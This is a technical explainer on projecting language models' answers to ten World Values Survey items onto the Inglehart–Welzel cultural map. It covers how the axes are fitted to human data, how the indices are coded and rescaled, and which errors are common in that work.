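# Projecting language-model survey answers onto the Inglehart–Welzel axes

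## What it means to place a language model on the map

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots the world's societies as points, with those that hold similar values closer together. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed it from survey answers. Its vertical axis runs from traditional values at the bottom to secular-rational values at the top, and its horizontal axis runs from survival values on the left to self-expression values on the right. Ten survey items are enough to compute a country's position on both axes. Since 2023, researchers have put the same ten items to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and used their answers to plot each model on the map.

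### The surveys

The human answers come from two survey programmes. The European Values Study (EVS) held its first round in 1981. The World Values Survey (WVS) grew out of it that same year under Inglehart at the University of Michigan and has since covered more than 120 societies, according to its dataset record. Both programmes survey nationally representative samples and repeat many questions from wave to wave. The European University Institute lists seven completed WVS waves, from 1981–1984 to 2017–2022, and an eighth whose fieldwork began in January 2024.

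Because the two programmes share so many questions, researchers can merge their files. The merged data, the Integrated Values Surveys (IVS), cover 1981 to 2022 and hold 666,907 cases, 442,473 from the WVS and 224,434 from the EVS, according to the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024). The reported number of countries and territories varies. The same page gives 115 in its text and 120 in its table, while *Integrated Values Surveys 1981-2022*, from GESIS, the German archive that prepares the EVS data, gives 118.

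### What the two axes stand for

*Exploring the Unknown* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2005) describes each axis by the values of people at its two ends. On the vertical axis, people in societies near the traditional end emphasise religion, ties between parents and children, and deference to authority. They are strongly patriotic and reject divorce, abortion, euthanasia and suicide. People in secular-rational societies have the opposite preferences. On the horizontal axis, people at the survival end put economic and physical security first, report low well-being, distrust others and tend to be intolerant of foreigners and homosexuals. People at the self-expression end are more trusting and tolerant, and care more about quality of life.

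Countries differ widely on these matters. *Changing Mass Priorities* (Inglehart and Welzel, 2010) reports that the share of people for whom God is very important ranges from 98 percent in the most traditional countries to 3 percent in the most secular. Inglehart and Welzel explain the axes with a theory of modernisation. Industrialisation moves a society up the vertical axis because factories and bureaucracies weaken religion's influence. The later shift to a service and knowledge economy moves it to the right because people who have grown up taking survival for granted turn to other goals. Rich countries therefore sit towards the upper right and poor ones towards the lower left, but history also affects their positions. English-speaking countries are more traditional than their wealth would predict, and decades of communist rule left societies more secular and more concerned with survival.

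The names of the axes are interpretations, and they have shifted a little over time. In the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the horizontal axis indicates how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, which is a narrower idea than the one above. The same announcement calls the drift towards the upper right an "emancipatory moral progression". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats the map as a field of relations, where distance shows how similar two value systems are and no corner is better than another. The arithmetic supports only this second reading, since nothing in it makes a higher score better.

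### The ten items

Many attitudes correlate with each axis, but five items per axis are enough to reproduce it. The table sorts the ten items following the University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data*, an undated help page that reprints the questions. Researchers usually refer to the items by WVS codes, such as F118 for the one on homosexuality.

| Axis | What the item asks | Answer that counts towards the traditional or survival end |
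|---|---|---|
| Traditional / secular-rational | How important God is in your life | Very important |
| Traditional / secular-rational | Which qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | Obedience and religious faith, over independence and determination |
| Traditional / secular-rational | Whether abortion is justifiable | Never |
| Traditional / secular-rational | How proud you are of your nationality | Very proud |
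| Traditional / secular-rational | Whether more respect for authority would be good or bad | Good |
| Survival / self-expression | Which aims your country should put first (post-materialist index) | Order and stable prices, over more say for the people and free speech |
| Survival / self-expression | How happy you are | Not very happy |
| Survival / self-expression | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | Never |
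| Survival / self-expression | Whether you have signed a petition, or might | Never would |
| Survival / self-expression | Whether most people can be trusted | You need to be very careful |

Some of these questions, such as those about happiness and signing petitions, are about feelings or acts rather than values in the ordinary sense. They are included because, among humans, the answers to them correlate with the answers to the others. The two items on what is justifiable come from the same list and use the same ten-point scale, but they belong to different axes.

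### z-scores, components and rotation

The items use different scales, from two options to ten, so the answers are first converted to a common unit, the z-score. An answer's z-score is the answer minus the human mean for that item, divided by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers scatter around the mean. In an invented example, people rate the importance of God at 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, so an answer of 10 has a z-score of 1 and an answer of 1 has a z-score of −2. If happiness, on its four-point scale, has a standard deviation of 0.75 in the same example, one step on that scale is worth 1.33 standard deviations, four times as much as one step on the scale for God. A one-step change in a language model's answer on a coarse scale can therefore move its position on the map a long way.

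Principal component analysis looks for the directions in which respondents differ most. Two items are enough to see how. Take the importance of God and the rejection of abortion, turn both into z-scores, and draw every respondent as a dot, with the first score measured across the page and the second up it. If the two answers had nothing to do with each other, the dots would form a round cloud. Since people who answer high on one tend to answer high on the other, the cloud stretches along the diagonal. That diagonal is the first principal component, and a person's place along it is

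(z₁ + z₂) / √2.

The second component is at right angles to the first and measures how far the two answers differ. If the correlation between the items is 0.6, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1.6 along the first component and 0.4 along the second. Keeping only each person's score on the first component therefore preserves 80 percent of the total variance of 2.

Ten items give ten such directions. The analysis ranks them by how much respondents differ along each, and the map keeps the first two as its axes. An item's loading is its correlation with an axis. In the University of Denver's table, which uses national averages from 65 societies, the importance of God has a loading of 0.91 on one axis, while distrust of other people has a loading of only 0.56 on the other.

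The first two directions may be hard to interpret, so they are then rotated. Each item can be plotted as a dot whose coordinates are its loadings on the two components. If five items cluster to the upper right and five to the lower right, each component mixes both groups. Rotating both axes together by 45 degrees about the origin keeps them at right angles and makes one axis pass through each cluster. Varimax chooses the angle that makes the squared loadings on each axis as unequal as possible, so that a few items load heavily on an axis and the rest hardly at all. The rotation doesn't change the distances between respondents.

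### How language models came onto the map

Researchers had given WVS questions to language models before anyone computed a model's position on the map. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) compared models with the survey question by question and left placing them on the map for future work. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) computed positions for OpenAI's models. The journal version (*PNAS Nexus*, 2024) covered five models, and all five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

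Placing a language model on the map is a way to test whether it leans towards one culture's values. Developers train these models on text that over-represents some parts of the world, and people increasingly write with their help. If a model has such a lean, its suggestions may pull users' emails and posts the same way without their noticing. Testing for this requires a human standard, which the map provides from representative samples. Countries' positions on it are also stable. Inglehart and Welzel report correlations between successive waves of 0.95 for the horizontal axis and 0.92 for the vertical axis. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) includes the map's compactness among its reasons for using the framework. Ten short questions yield a point that any reader can compare with Sweden or Jordan.

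The practice has spread beyond the original five models. In June 2026 *The Economist* gave the WVS questionnaire to twenty-five models and placed them on the map, according to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026). Other researchers have kept the axes but changed the input or the scoring. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) derives positions from models' answers to written scenarios, and *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) weights every component of an axis equally instead of using the weights fitted to human data.

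### The order of the steps

In the form that Tao and colleagues gave it, with the checks that later work adds, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fit the two axes to human answers from the IVS and compute each country's position. This gives the reference map.
2. Fix the rule that turns each possible answer into a number, including the two indices.
3. Write a prompt for each item: an opening sentence that tells the model who is answering (the respondent descriptor), the question, and the permitted forms of reply.
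4. Put the prompts to the model, having chosen how much randomness to allow and how often to repeat each one.
5. Read the replies, and decide what to do where the model refused or broke the format.
6. Convert the answers to z-scores with the human means and standard deviations, weight and add them for each axis, and rescale the two sums to the units of the published map. The result is the model point.
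7. Estimate how far the point would move under other wordings or repeated runs.
8. Measure its distance from the countries.

### One system among populations

The main difficulty is that the axes summarise differences among people and among societies. Deriving them by principal component analysis requires many respondents who answer differently. A language model is a single system, and one set of ten answers from it gives only one point, which is too little data to compute axes from. Researchers therefore use the axes derived from human answers, which assumes that the model's answers correlate with one another roughly as human answers do.

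That assumption is weaker for one person than for a nation. Inglehart and Welzel report that the two axes explain more than 70 percent of the variance between countries on the ten indicators. Tao and colleagues, who ran the analysis on individual respondents, got 39 percent. Averaging over a national sample cancels out much of the difference between individuals, so Italy has a stable place on the map even though individual Italians can fall anywhere on it. Inglehart and Welzel repeat the sociologist William Robinson's warning that a relationship among groups need not hold among individuals. For language models, there is some direct evidence against the assumption. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, cite work by Abdurahman and colleagues in which models' answers to psychological questionnaires varied too little and did not reproduce the relations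 among traits found in human samples.

Any ten answers produce a point on the map, so the coordinates don't show whether the combination of answers is odd. For *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) had a model write 93,312 fictional people, one for every combination of levels on ten cultural variables. They then had a model answer the ten items as each person, which gave every persona a pair of coordinates. Across these personas, secular and self-expression values correlate negatively, whereas rich countries score high on both. The study's design made this likely because it represented rare combinations of values as often as common ones.

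A country's position also has causes that a model's lacks, even when the model lands beside it. In Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 analysis, national income, the make-up of the workforce, years under communist rule and cultural heritage together explained 82 percent of the variance in countries' positions in the first three waves. A model also has no nationality and has never signed a petition, so its answers to items about national pride or petitions can only be guesses about the respondent the prompt describes.

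The prompt therefore has a great deal of influence. With the descriptor "an average human being", GPT-4o's point lay 4.10 map units from Jordan (a map unit is one unit of distance on the published map). When Tao and colleagues added that this person was born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. Even a prompt that names no country has its own particular wording, so its result can't simply be read as the model's default. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that each answer mixes random variation between runs and sensitivity to wording with whatever cultural leaning the model has. When they kept the respondent an unspecified human being but changed the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative, the largest shift was 2.41 map units for Mistral-7B, a small French model, and 0.11 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B.

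## Fitting the two axes to human survey data

Each language model's position on the map depends on a fit to human survey data that researchers make before they prompt any model. The fit supplies the human mean and standard deviation of each item, the weights that turn ten z-scores into two coordinates, and the country positions plotted around the model. Tao and colleagues fitted the axes to individual respondents, whereas Inglehart and Welzel's best-known figures come from national averages. The axes have the same names in both fits, but the loadings, shares of variance and units differ, so combining numbers from the two fits produces a wrong map.

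### Respondents and weights

Tao and colleagues used the three most recent waves in the IVS, which run from 2005 to 2022. The WVS covered 95 countries and territories and the EVS covered 47. Thirty took part in both, so the combined data cover 112. Tao and colleagues kept both sets of respondents for those thirty and, following guidance from the WVS Association, kept every wave in which a country took part. The resulting dataset has 393,536 responses.

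Each respondent has a weight, stored in the variable S017, which corrects for differences between the make-up of the sample and that of the population. If women are 60 percent of a sample but half of the population, each woman's answers count 0.83 times and each man's 1.25 times. These weights balance groups within a country but not countries against one another, so a country with 6,000 respondents over four surveys has about six times as much influence on the axes as a country with one survey of 1,000. The thirty countries with double coverage all took part in the EVS, a European programme, so Europe probably has more influence on the fit than its number of countries would suggest.

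### Missing answers and the correlation matrix

After converting the answers to z-scores, the researcher computes the correlation between every pair of the ten items, 45 pairs in all. Many respondents skip a question or say they don't know, so the researcher also has to decide how to handle the missing answers.

De Benedictis, Rondinelli and Vinciotti (2020), in *Cultures as networks of cultural traits*, give the rates of missing answers for 54 countries in the sixth WVS wave. Overall the rates are low, from 0.3 percent for the autonomy index to 5.6 percent for homosexuality, but if the gaps were independent of one another, about 28 percent of respondents would lack at least one of the ten answers. The gaps also cluster by country. More than 30 percent of respondents have no valid answer on petitions in Algeria, on homosexuality in Yemen and on the post-materialist index in New Zealand.

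Listwise deletion drops every respondent who is missing any answer. Tao and colleagues used pairwise deletion, which computes each correlation from everyone who answered both items. A Yemeni who skipped the question on homosexuality still counts towards the correlation between happiness and trust. SPSS Tutorials' *SPSS Factor Analysis*, a guide to a widely used statistics program, recommends the same setting because listwise deletion would shrink its example to the 149 people with complete answers. But with pairwise deletion each correlation describes a slightly different group of people, and in a small sample the 45 correlations can be mutually inconsistent. This is unlikely to matter with hundreds of thousands of respondents.

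### Two components and a rotation

The correlations form a ten-by-ten matrix, R. A principal component is a direction v that R stretches without turning:

Rv = λv.

The eigenvalue λ is the variance of the respondents' positions along that direction. Every z-scored item has a variance of 1, so the ten eigenvalues add up to 10, and a component's share of the variance is λ/10. The first two components in Tao and colleagues' fit explain 39 percent of the variance, so their eigenvalues add up to about 3.9. If the ten items were unrelated, any two components would explain about 20 percent in a sample this large.

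Varimax then rotates the two components, which divides the 3.9 differently between the axes but leaves the total unchanged. The axes are uncorrelated because the analyst chose a rotation that keeps them so. Inglehart and Welzel's *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), which set out the ten-item version of the map, reports basically similar results from oblimin, a rotation that lets the axes correlate.

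### From respondents to countries

Each respondent gets two scores, which Tao and colleagues rescaled to the units of the published map. They averaged these scores over each country's respondents in each survey year, then averaged the yearly means to get one point per country. They describe using the weights in the component analysis but don't mention them for the averages, so anyone repeating the work has to decide whether to weight the averages too.

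Averaging in two stages gives each survey year the same influence, whatever its sample size. Suppose a country's 1,000 respondents in 2006 average 0.2 on the horizontal axis and its 3,000 respondents in 2018 average 1.0. The two-stage mean is 0.6, while pooling all 4,000 people would give 0.8. Both are below the country's latest position of 1.0. Differences between survey years this far apart can reflect real changes in opinion. Inglehart and Welzel's book reports that the share of Dutch people who thought homosexuality never justifiable fell from 22 percent in 1981 to 7 percent in 1999. The choice of survey year therefore affects how far a model appears to be from a country.

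### Why five countries disappear

Of the 112 countries, 107 appear on Tao and colleagues' map. Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are missing because nobody surveyed there has valid answers to all ten questions. Pairwise deletion lets respondents with missing answers contribute to the correlations, but they still can't be scored, because a score is a weighted sum of all ten answers.

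The same rule affects countries that stay on the map. At least a third of the Yemeni respondents in the sixth wave would have no score because they gave no valid answer on homosexuality. Yemen's point would then represent only the people who answered. If those who declined are more disapproving, the point would lie too far towards self-expression.

The five countries could also be included. The World Values Survey's *The Inglehart-Welzel World Cultural Map* (2020), a preliminary version of that year's map, includes Egypt, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. A note in Inglehart and Welzel's 2005 book describes a way to place such countries. When an item was missing from their country-level data, Inglehart and Welzel borrowed it from another survey of the same country. For Bangladesh in 1995, they used its answer on homosexuality from 2000, and for the United States in 1981, they took the post-materialist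 index from a 1980 election survey. Where no such survey existed, they ranked all societies on the most closely correlated item and took the average of the two neighbours in the ranking. They did this less than 1 percent of the time.

Borrowing keeps a country on the map but loses some accuracy. Inglehart and Welzel concede that it understates change over time in Bangladesh. A researcher can instead require complete items in every survey a country took part in, which can only shorten the list of 107. These decisions matter for language models because a country that isn't on the map can't be a model's nearest or farthest neighbour. All five missing countries, including Uzbekistan, are predominantly Muslim societies in the Middle East or Central Asia, with few close substitutes among the English-speaking and Protestant European countries the models landed near.

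### Individuals or national averages

Inglehart first fitted the map in 1997, using national averages on 22 variables from 43 societies. *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values* (Inglehart and Baker 2000) extended the evidence to three waves and 65 societies. In their 2005 book, Inglehart and Welzel cut the 22 variables to ten, because a country missing any one variable drops out of the analysis. Each five-item axis still correlates with its eleven-item predecessor at 0.95 or above. Inglehart and Welzel chose these ten because all four waves then available included them in the same format, and they say that other items might measure the axes more sensitively.

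The book reports that two factors explain 71 percent of the variance in national averages from more than 200 surveys in 78 societies. They explain 39 percent of the variance among individual respondents from 125 surveys in 65 societies, the same share as in Tao and colleagues' fit. De Benedictis and colleagues also got 71 percent, using the averages of 54 countries.

A small example shows how far averaging can raise the figure. Take two items, and split each answer into the country's average and the person's departure from it. Say that 30 percent of each item's variance lies between countries, where the two items correlate at 0.8, and that 70 percent lies within countries, where they correlate at only 0.1. Across all individuals the correlation is

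0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31,

and the first component explains (1 + 0.31) / 2, or 65.5 percent of the variance. With 1,000 respondents per country, the personal departures nearly cancel out in each average. The averages correlate at almost 0.8, and the first component explains 90 percent.

Inglehart and Welzel attribute the gap to random measurement error, which mostly cancels out in a national mean. Error surely explains part of the gap, but averaging also removes real disagreement between people in the same country, such as a devout Italian and her secular neighbour. The 71 percent is therefore a share of a smaller total, the differences between countries, and doesn't mean that the axes describe any individual's answers better.

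The table gives the loadings from the 2005 book at both levels. For comparison, it adds the country-level figures that the University of Denver page reprints from the 1990 and 1996 surveys.

| Item | Code | Country level, 65 societies | Country level, 78 societies | Individual level, 65 societies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional end** | | | | |
| God is very important | F063 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
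| Obedience and faith over independence and determination | Y003 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | F120 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Strong national pride | G006 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority | E018 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival end** | | | | |
| Economic and physical security first | Y002 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Not very happy | A008 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
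| Homosexuality is never justifiable | F118 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Has not signed and would not sign a petition | E025 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | A165 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Nine of the ten loadings are roughly 0.2 to 0.3 lower at the individual level than at the country level. The exception is trust, which has the weakest loading of all. Its individual-level loading is 0.44, so the axis accounts for only 19 percent of the variance in individuals' answers (the square of the loading). Even for the importance of God, the strongest item, the axis accounts for only about half of the individual-level variance.

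All these loadings are positive because Inglehart and Welzel worded each item towards the traditional or survival end, although the positive direction of their axes is secular and self-expressive. In a new fit, the signs depend on how the survey file codes each item. The book divides the 71 percent into 46 percent for the traditional axis and 25 percent for the survival axis. But the squared country-level loadings of the five survival items add up to 2.77, or 27.7 percent of the variance in ten items. Because this exceeds 25 percent, the book's shares must describe the factors before rotation. The individual-level figures show the same discrepancy, so only the totals are safe to compare with a new fit.

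A matching total is still weak evidence that the axes match. De Benedictis and colleagues didn't rotate their components, and their 71 percent describes different axes. Their horizontal axis mixes items from both groups, with God, trust and petitions towards one end and tolerance of homosexuality and abortion towards the other. Happiness and the post-materialist index dominate the vertical axis, with unhappy and materialist societies at the top. They interpret a downward move as a shift towards secular-rational values. That would make Russia and Ukraine, which stand out at the top of the map, strongly traditional, although decades of communist rule tend to leave societies more secular. The vertical axis looks more like a contrast between the two sets of values, which a rotation would have separated.

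The individual-level fit is the closer match for a language model, since a model usually answers each item with one whole number, as a person does. But its answers still aren't comparable with national averages. On the trust item, 1 means that most people can be trusted and 2 means that you need to be careful. Country means in De Benedictis and colleagues' data run from 1.33 in the Netherlands to 1.97 in the Philippines, so a model that answers 1 scores as more trusting than every country on the map, whichever fit the researcher uses.

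Researchers can also fit both levels separately for each wave. According to the University of the Philippines' *Researchers develop a method for creating maps that show how national cultures* (2026), the physicists John Lawrence Euste, Hannah Christina Arjonillo and Caesar Saloma did this to follow changes across the seven waves. Separate fits suit that purpose, but each has its own axes, so the same ten answers from a model would have a slightly different position in every wave. Pooling the waves, as Tao and colleagues did, gives all models a single pair of axes.

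### What the rescaling constants do

The scores that come out of the fit are not yet in the units of the published map. Tao and colleagues convert them with

x = 1.81 × (survival/self-expression score) + 0.38

y = 1.61 × (traditional/secular-rational score) − 0.01.

The constants come from the WVS Association's official instructions. The World Values Survey site lists a page titled "Building the Tradrat and Survself factors", which uses the site's short names for the two scores.

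The constants work only with scores for individual respondents, from a model fitted to individuals, as in Tao and colleagues' use of them. The scores must have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1 across those respondents. The label of the ready-made score in the IVS file suggests that it has this format. The Quality of Government Institute (QoG) in Gothenburg uses that label, *REGR factor score 1 for analysis 1*, as the title of its catalogue entry. SPSS attaches the label automatically when it saves standardised factor scores by its regression method.

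Scikit-learn, a common Python library, does not standardise component scores by default, so the variance of each component's scores equals its eigenvalue. A component that explains 25 percent of the variance in ten items has an eigenvalue of 2.5, and its scores have a standard deviation of 1.58. Multiplying these scores by 1.81 places every country about 58 percent too far from the centre.

Applying the constants to country-level scores would cause a similar error by spreading the countries too far apart. Country-level scores already have a standard deviation of 1 across countries, whereas country averages of individual scores are closer together because much of the variation lies within countries. Multiplying by more than 1 spreads those averages out, which may be why the constants exist, though Tao and colleagues don't give a reason.

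The rescaling keeps the order of countries along each axis, but it can change which country is nearest to a model, because one unit of score becomes 1.81 map units horizontally and 1.61 vertically. Suppose one country differs from a model by 1.00 on the horizontal score alone and another differs by 1.08 on the vertical score alone. The first country is nearer before rescaling, but the second is nearer afterwards, at 1.74 map units from the model compared with 1.81 for the first.

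### Order and sign

The data don't determine the sign of an axis, because if v satisfies Rv = λv, so does −v. The sign that appears depends on the software. The order of the two axes is only slightly more stable. The survival/self-expression axis comes first in Tao and colleagues' fit, but the traditional/secular-rational axis comes first in the 2005 book and in the label of the ready-made IVS score. The order may differ because the two axes account for similar shares of the variance. In the individual-level loadings in the table, the five traditional items contribute 18.5 percent of the variance to their own axis and the five survival items 15.2 percent to theirs, so a change of waves or countries could reverse the order.

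Copying the formula as "first component times 1.81" is therefore risky, because the constants belong to the named axes. A researcher has to identify each axis by its loadings before applying them. Homosexuality (F118) and the importance of God (F063) are convenient markers. On the original survey scales, where 10 means "always justifiable" for F118 and "very important" for F063, F118 should load positively on the horizontal axis and F063 negatively on the vertical one. If either sign is wrong, multiplying all the scores and loadings on that axis by −1 corrects it.

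The researcher has to reverse the sign before rescaling the scores. A respondent with a correct horizontal score of 1 belongs at 1.81 + 0.38 = 2.19. If the software returns −1 and the researcher rescales first, the result is −1.43, which becomes 1.43 when the sign is reversed. Every point ends up 0.76 map units too far to the left. Because countries and models all shift by the same amount, the distances between them remain correct, and the error is noticeable only when someone compares the map with published coordinates.

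### Checking the fit against published scores

Comparing the fitted country positions with published ones, matched by country name, takes a few minutes and catches most errors in the fit. The published positions are in a spreadsheet the World Values Survey released with its 2023 map, and in a 2022 file of map scores on its site. A language model's position can't be used for this check because its correct position isn't known.

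The loadings are the best first check, since they should resemble the individual-level column in the table above. Next, the fitted and published coordinates should correlate highly across countries, but this is not enough, because a correlation ignores shifts and changes of scale. A regression of the published coordinates on the fitted ones detects those too, and should have a slope near 1 and an intercept near 0. Departures from this pattern usually point to a specific mistake.

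| Result of the comparison | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Correlation near −1 on one axis | Reversed sign |
| Fitted x matches published y, and the reverse | Swapped axes |
| Each fitted axis correlates substantially with both published axes | No rotation (some correlation is normal, since rich countries score high on both) |
| Slope near 1.81 horizontally and 1.61 vertically | No rescaling |
| Slope well below 1 | Constants applied to unstandardised scores |
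| Slope near 1, but a constant horizontal gap of 0.76 | Sign flipped after rescaling |

Even a correct fit will not match published country scores exactly. Tao and colleagues' country points average up to 17 years of surveys, so a published score based on other years will differ wherever values have changed. Countries with a single survey since 2005 give the cleanest comparison. Large gaps between their fitted and published scores suggest a problem with the weights, the coding or the treatment of missing answers.

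How accurate the fit needs to be depends on the claim. GPT-4o's point was 0.20 map units from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but more than 4 from Jordan. A fit that misplaces countries by 0.3 units on average can still support the claim that GPT-4o is far from Jordan, but not that Finland is the closest country.

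## Recoding the ten items

Replies to the ten items are ratings, letters, pairs of goals or lists of qualities, and all of them need numeric codes before they can be converted to z-scores. A model's answers must use the codes the surveys already have for human answers, because the means, standard deviations and weights from the fit apply only to answers coded that way.

### The codes

The table follows the University of Denver's list of questions and answer codes. The directions in the last column match the signs in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, which scores the same questions using data from WVS waves 4 to 7.

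| Code | Question | Answer codes | A higher code means | End that a high code favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A008 | How happy are you, taking all things together? | 1 very, 2 quite, 3 not very, 4 not at all | Less happy | Survival |
| A165 | Can most people be trusted? | 1 most can be trusted, 2 need to be very careful | Less trusting | Survival |
| E018 | Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | 1 good, 2 don't mind, 3 bad | Less deferential | Secular-rational |
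| E025 | Have you signed a petition? | 1 have done, 2 might do, 3 would never do | Less willing to sign | Survival |
| F063 | How important is God in your life? | 1 not at all, to 10 very | More religious | Traditional |
| F118 | Is homosexuality justifiable? | 1 never, to 10 always | More accepting | Self-expression |
| F120 | Is abortion justifiable? | 1 never, to 10 always | More accepting | Secular-rational |
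| G006 | How proud are you of your nationality? | 1 very, 2 quite, 3 not very, 4 not at all | Less proud | Secular-rational |
| Y002 | Which two of four national goals matter most? | 1 materialist, 2 mixed, 3 post-materialist | More post-materialist | Self-expression |
| Y003 | Which qualities should children learn? | −2 to +2 | More weight on autonomy | Secular-rational |

The codes mostly follow the order of the answers on the questionnaire, so 1 means "very happy" on one item and "never justifiable" on another. A high code indicates secular-rational or self-expression values on six items and traditional or survival values on the other four. The items don't need to be recoded to point the same way before the fit, because an item that points the other way gets a weight with the opposite sign.

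Tao and colleagues asked models to answer most items with these codes, but to use letters for trust (A or B) and petitions (A, B or C). Their second option for happiness is "quite happy", as in the table. The WVS has used "rather happy" since its fifth wave, but the code is still 2.

### How the post-materialist index works

Y002 comes from a question about the country's aims for the next ten years. The respondent makes a first and a second choice from four goals:

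1. keeping order in the country
2. a greater say for the public in what the government decides
3. keeping prices stable
4. defending free speech

Goals 1 and 3 are materialist, and goals 2 and 4 are post-materialist. The index is

Y002 = 1 + the number of post-materialist goals among the two choices.

The order of the choices does not affect the score. Of the twelve ordered pairs, two score 1, two score 3 and the other eight score 2. When Tao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo answer as a person from Japan, one of its replies was "2, 1", which scores 2 because it names one goal of each type. *Accurate in space* instead asks models for a probability for each of the twelve pairs and uses those probabilities to compute an average score. A model that gives 20 percent to materialist pairs, 50 percent to mixed pairs and 30 percent to post-materialist pairs scores 2.1.

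Few people score 3. In the sixth WVS wave, 36.6 percent of valid answers were materialist, 55.3 percent mixed and 8 percent post-materialist, according to *Post-materialist index (4-item) (Y002)*, a record in the International Household Survey Network's survey catalogue.

A similar variable, Y001, counts how many of five post-materialist goals a respondent picks from three lists of four. It runs from 0 to 5, as in DataFirst's *Post-Materialist index 12-item (Y001)*, a record of the South African data. QoG's *Variable: Post-Materialist index 4-item* mistakenly gives the 4-item index the same range, with 0 for materialist and 5 for post-materialist. A researcher who followed that description and coded a fully post-materialist model as 5 would place it more than five standard deviations above the human mean. Any 0, 4 or 5 in the 4-item column indicates this mistake.

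### How the autonomy index works

For Y003, respondents see a list of qualities that children can learn at home and choose up to five. Only four of the qualities count. With 1 for a quality the respondent chose and 0 for one left out, the index is

Y003 = (independence + determination) − (religious faith + obedience).

Someone who picks independence and determination but neither religious faith nor obedience scores +2, and someone who does the opposite scores −2. The other items, such as hard work, imagination and tolerance, add nothing to the score but count toward the limit of five.

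The University of Denver swaps the two halves of this formula, giving (faith + obedience) − (independence + determination). That is also correct, because its questionnaire codes a chosen quality as 1 and an unmentioned one as 2. A respondent who picks only faith and obedience then scores (1 + 1) − (2 + 2) = −2. With codes of 1 and 0, the same formula gives +2 and reverses the index. *Inglehart's values*, an undated one-page list of the ten items, can also mislead readers about the index's direction. It describes the index as mentioning obedience and faith and not mentioning independence and determination, but those answers produce a low score.

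A score of 0 is ambiguous because six of the sixteen possible combinations of answers on the four qualities produce it. A person who names all four, a person who names none and a person who names only independence and obedience all score 0. In the sixth wave, 31.4 percent of respondents scored 0, compared with 9.7 percent at −2 and 11.4 percent at +2, according to IHSN's *Autonomy Index (Y003)* (2021).

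QoG's *Autonomy Index* states that the index exists only for respondents with an answer on all four qualities. If a model's list leaves out a quality, that counts as an answer of "not chosen", so any readable list yields a score. QoG's *Emancipative Values: Autonomy Component* describes a separate, similarly named measure by Welzel, which uses independence, imagination and the absence of obedience, and runs from 0 to 1.

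The autonomy index is much more stable than the post-materialist index (Y002) when researchers repeat or reword the prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad computed a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and item, dividing the spread of one model's answers across runs and wordings by the spread between models. The median was 0.00 for the autonomy index, the lowest of the ten items, and 1.18 for the post-materialist index, the second highest after abortion, at 1.38. The coding rules may explain part of this difference. A model that swaps tolerance for hard work keeps its autonomy score, but one that swaps free speech for stable prices always moves a full step on Y002, about 1.6 human standard deviations.

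### Ten answers from an imagined model

Suppose a model gives the replies in the next table. The human means for comparison come from *Accurate in space*. That study scores the four child qualities separately, so the mean for Y003 combines its four proportions.

| Item | Reply | Code | Human mean | Side of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A008 | Quite happy | 2 | 1.89 | Survival |
| A165 | Most people can be trusted | 1 | 1.72 | Self-expression |
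| E018 | Doesn't mind more respect for authority | 2 | 1.55 | Secular-rational |
| E025 | Has signed a petition | 1 | 2.20 | Self-expression |
| F063 | 5 | 5 | 7.67 | Secular-rational |
| F118 | 10 | 10 | 3.58 | Self-expression |
| F120 | 8 | 8 | 3.23 | Secular-rational |
| G006 | Quite proud | 2 | 1.55 | Secular-rational |
| Y002 | Goals 2 and 4 | 3 | 1.78 | Self-expression |
| Y003 | Independence, responsibility, imagination, tolerance, determination | +2 | 0.07 | Secular-rational |

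Goals 2 and 4 are both post-materialist, so Y002 is 1 + 2 = 3. The list of qualities includes independence and determination but not faith or obedience, so Y003 is 2 − 0 = +2. Responsibility, imagination and tolerance don't affect it.

Several of these answers sound moderate but fall on the secular side of the human average. Not minding about greater respect for authority is the middle option, but it counts as secular because most people favour more respect. In the WVS file for 1981 to 2008, 61.8 percent of valid answers were "good thing" and only 12.8 percent were "bad thing", according to IHSN's *future changes* (2013). "Quite proud" also counts as secular, since the average person is closer to "very proud", and so does a 5 for the importance of God. A model that picks middle options to avoid taking sides is therefore placed higher on the map. The 10 for homosexuality is realistic, since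 GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi3-Mini all gave it consistently in Nguyen and Ahmad's tests.

### Reversed scales and unconverted letters

A researcher reverses a scale by reading its codes in the wrong order, for instance by taking 4 to mean "very happy". Reversing both the human and the model answers changes nothing on the map, because the human mean reverses too and the item's weight changes sign. Reversing only one set puts the model in the wrong place. If only the model's answers were reversed, the imagined model's 2 for happiness would become a 3, a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, and its 10 for homosexuality would become a 1, a shift of 2.8.

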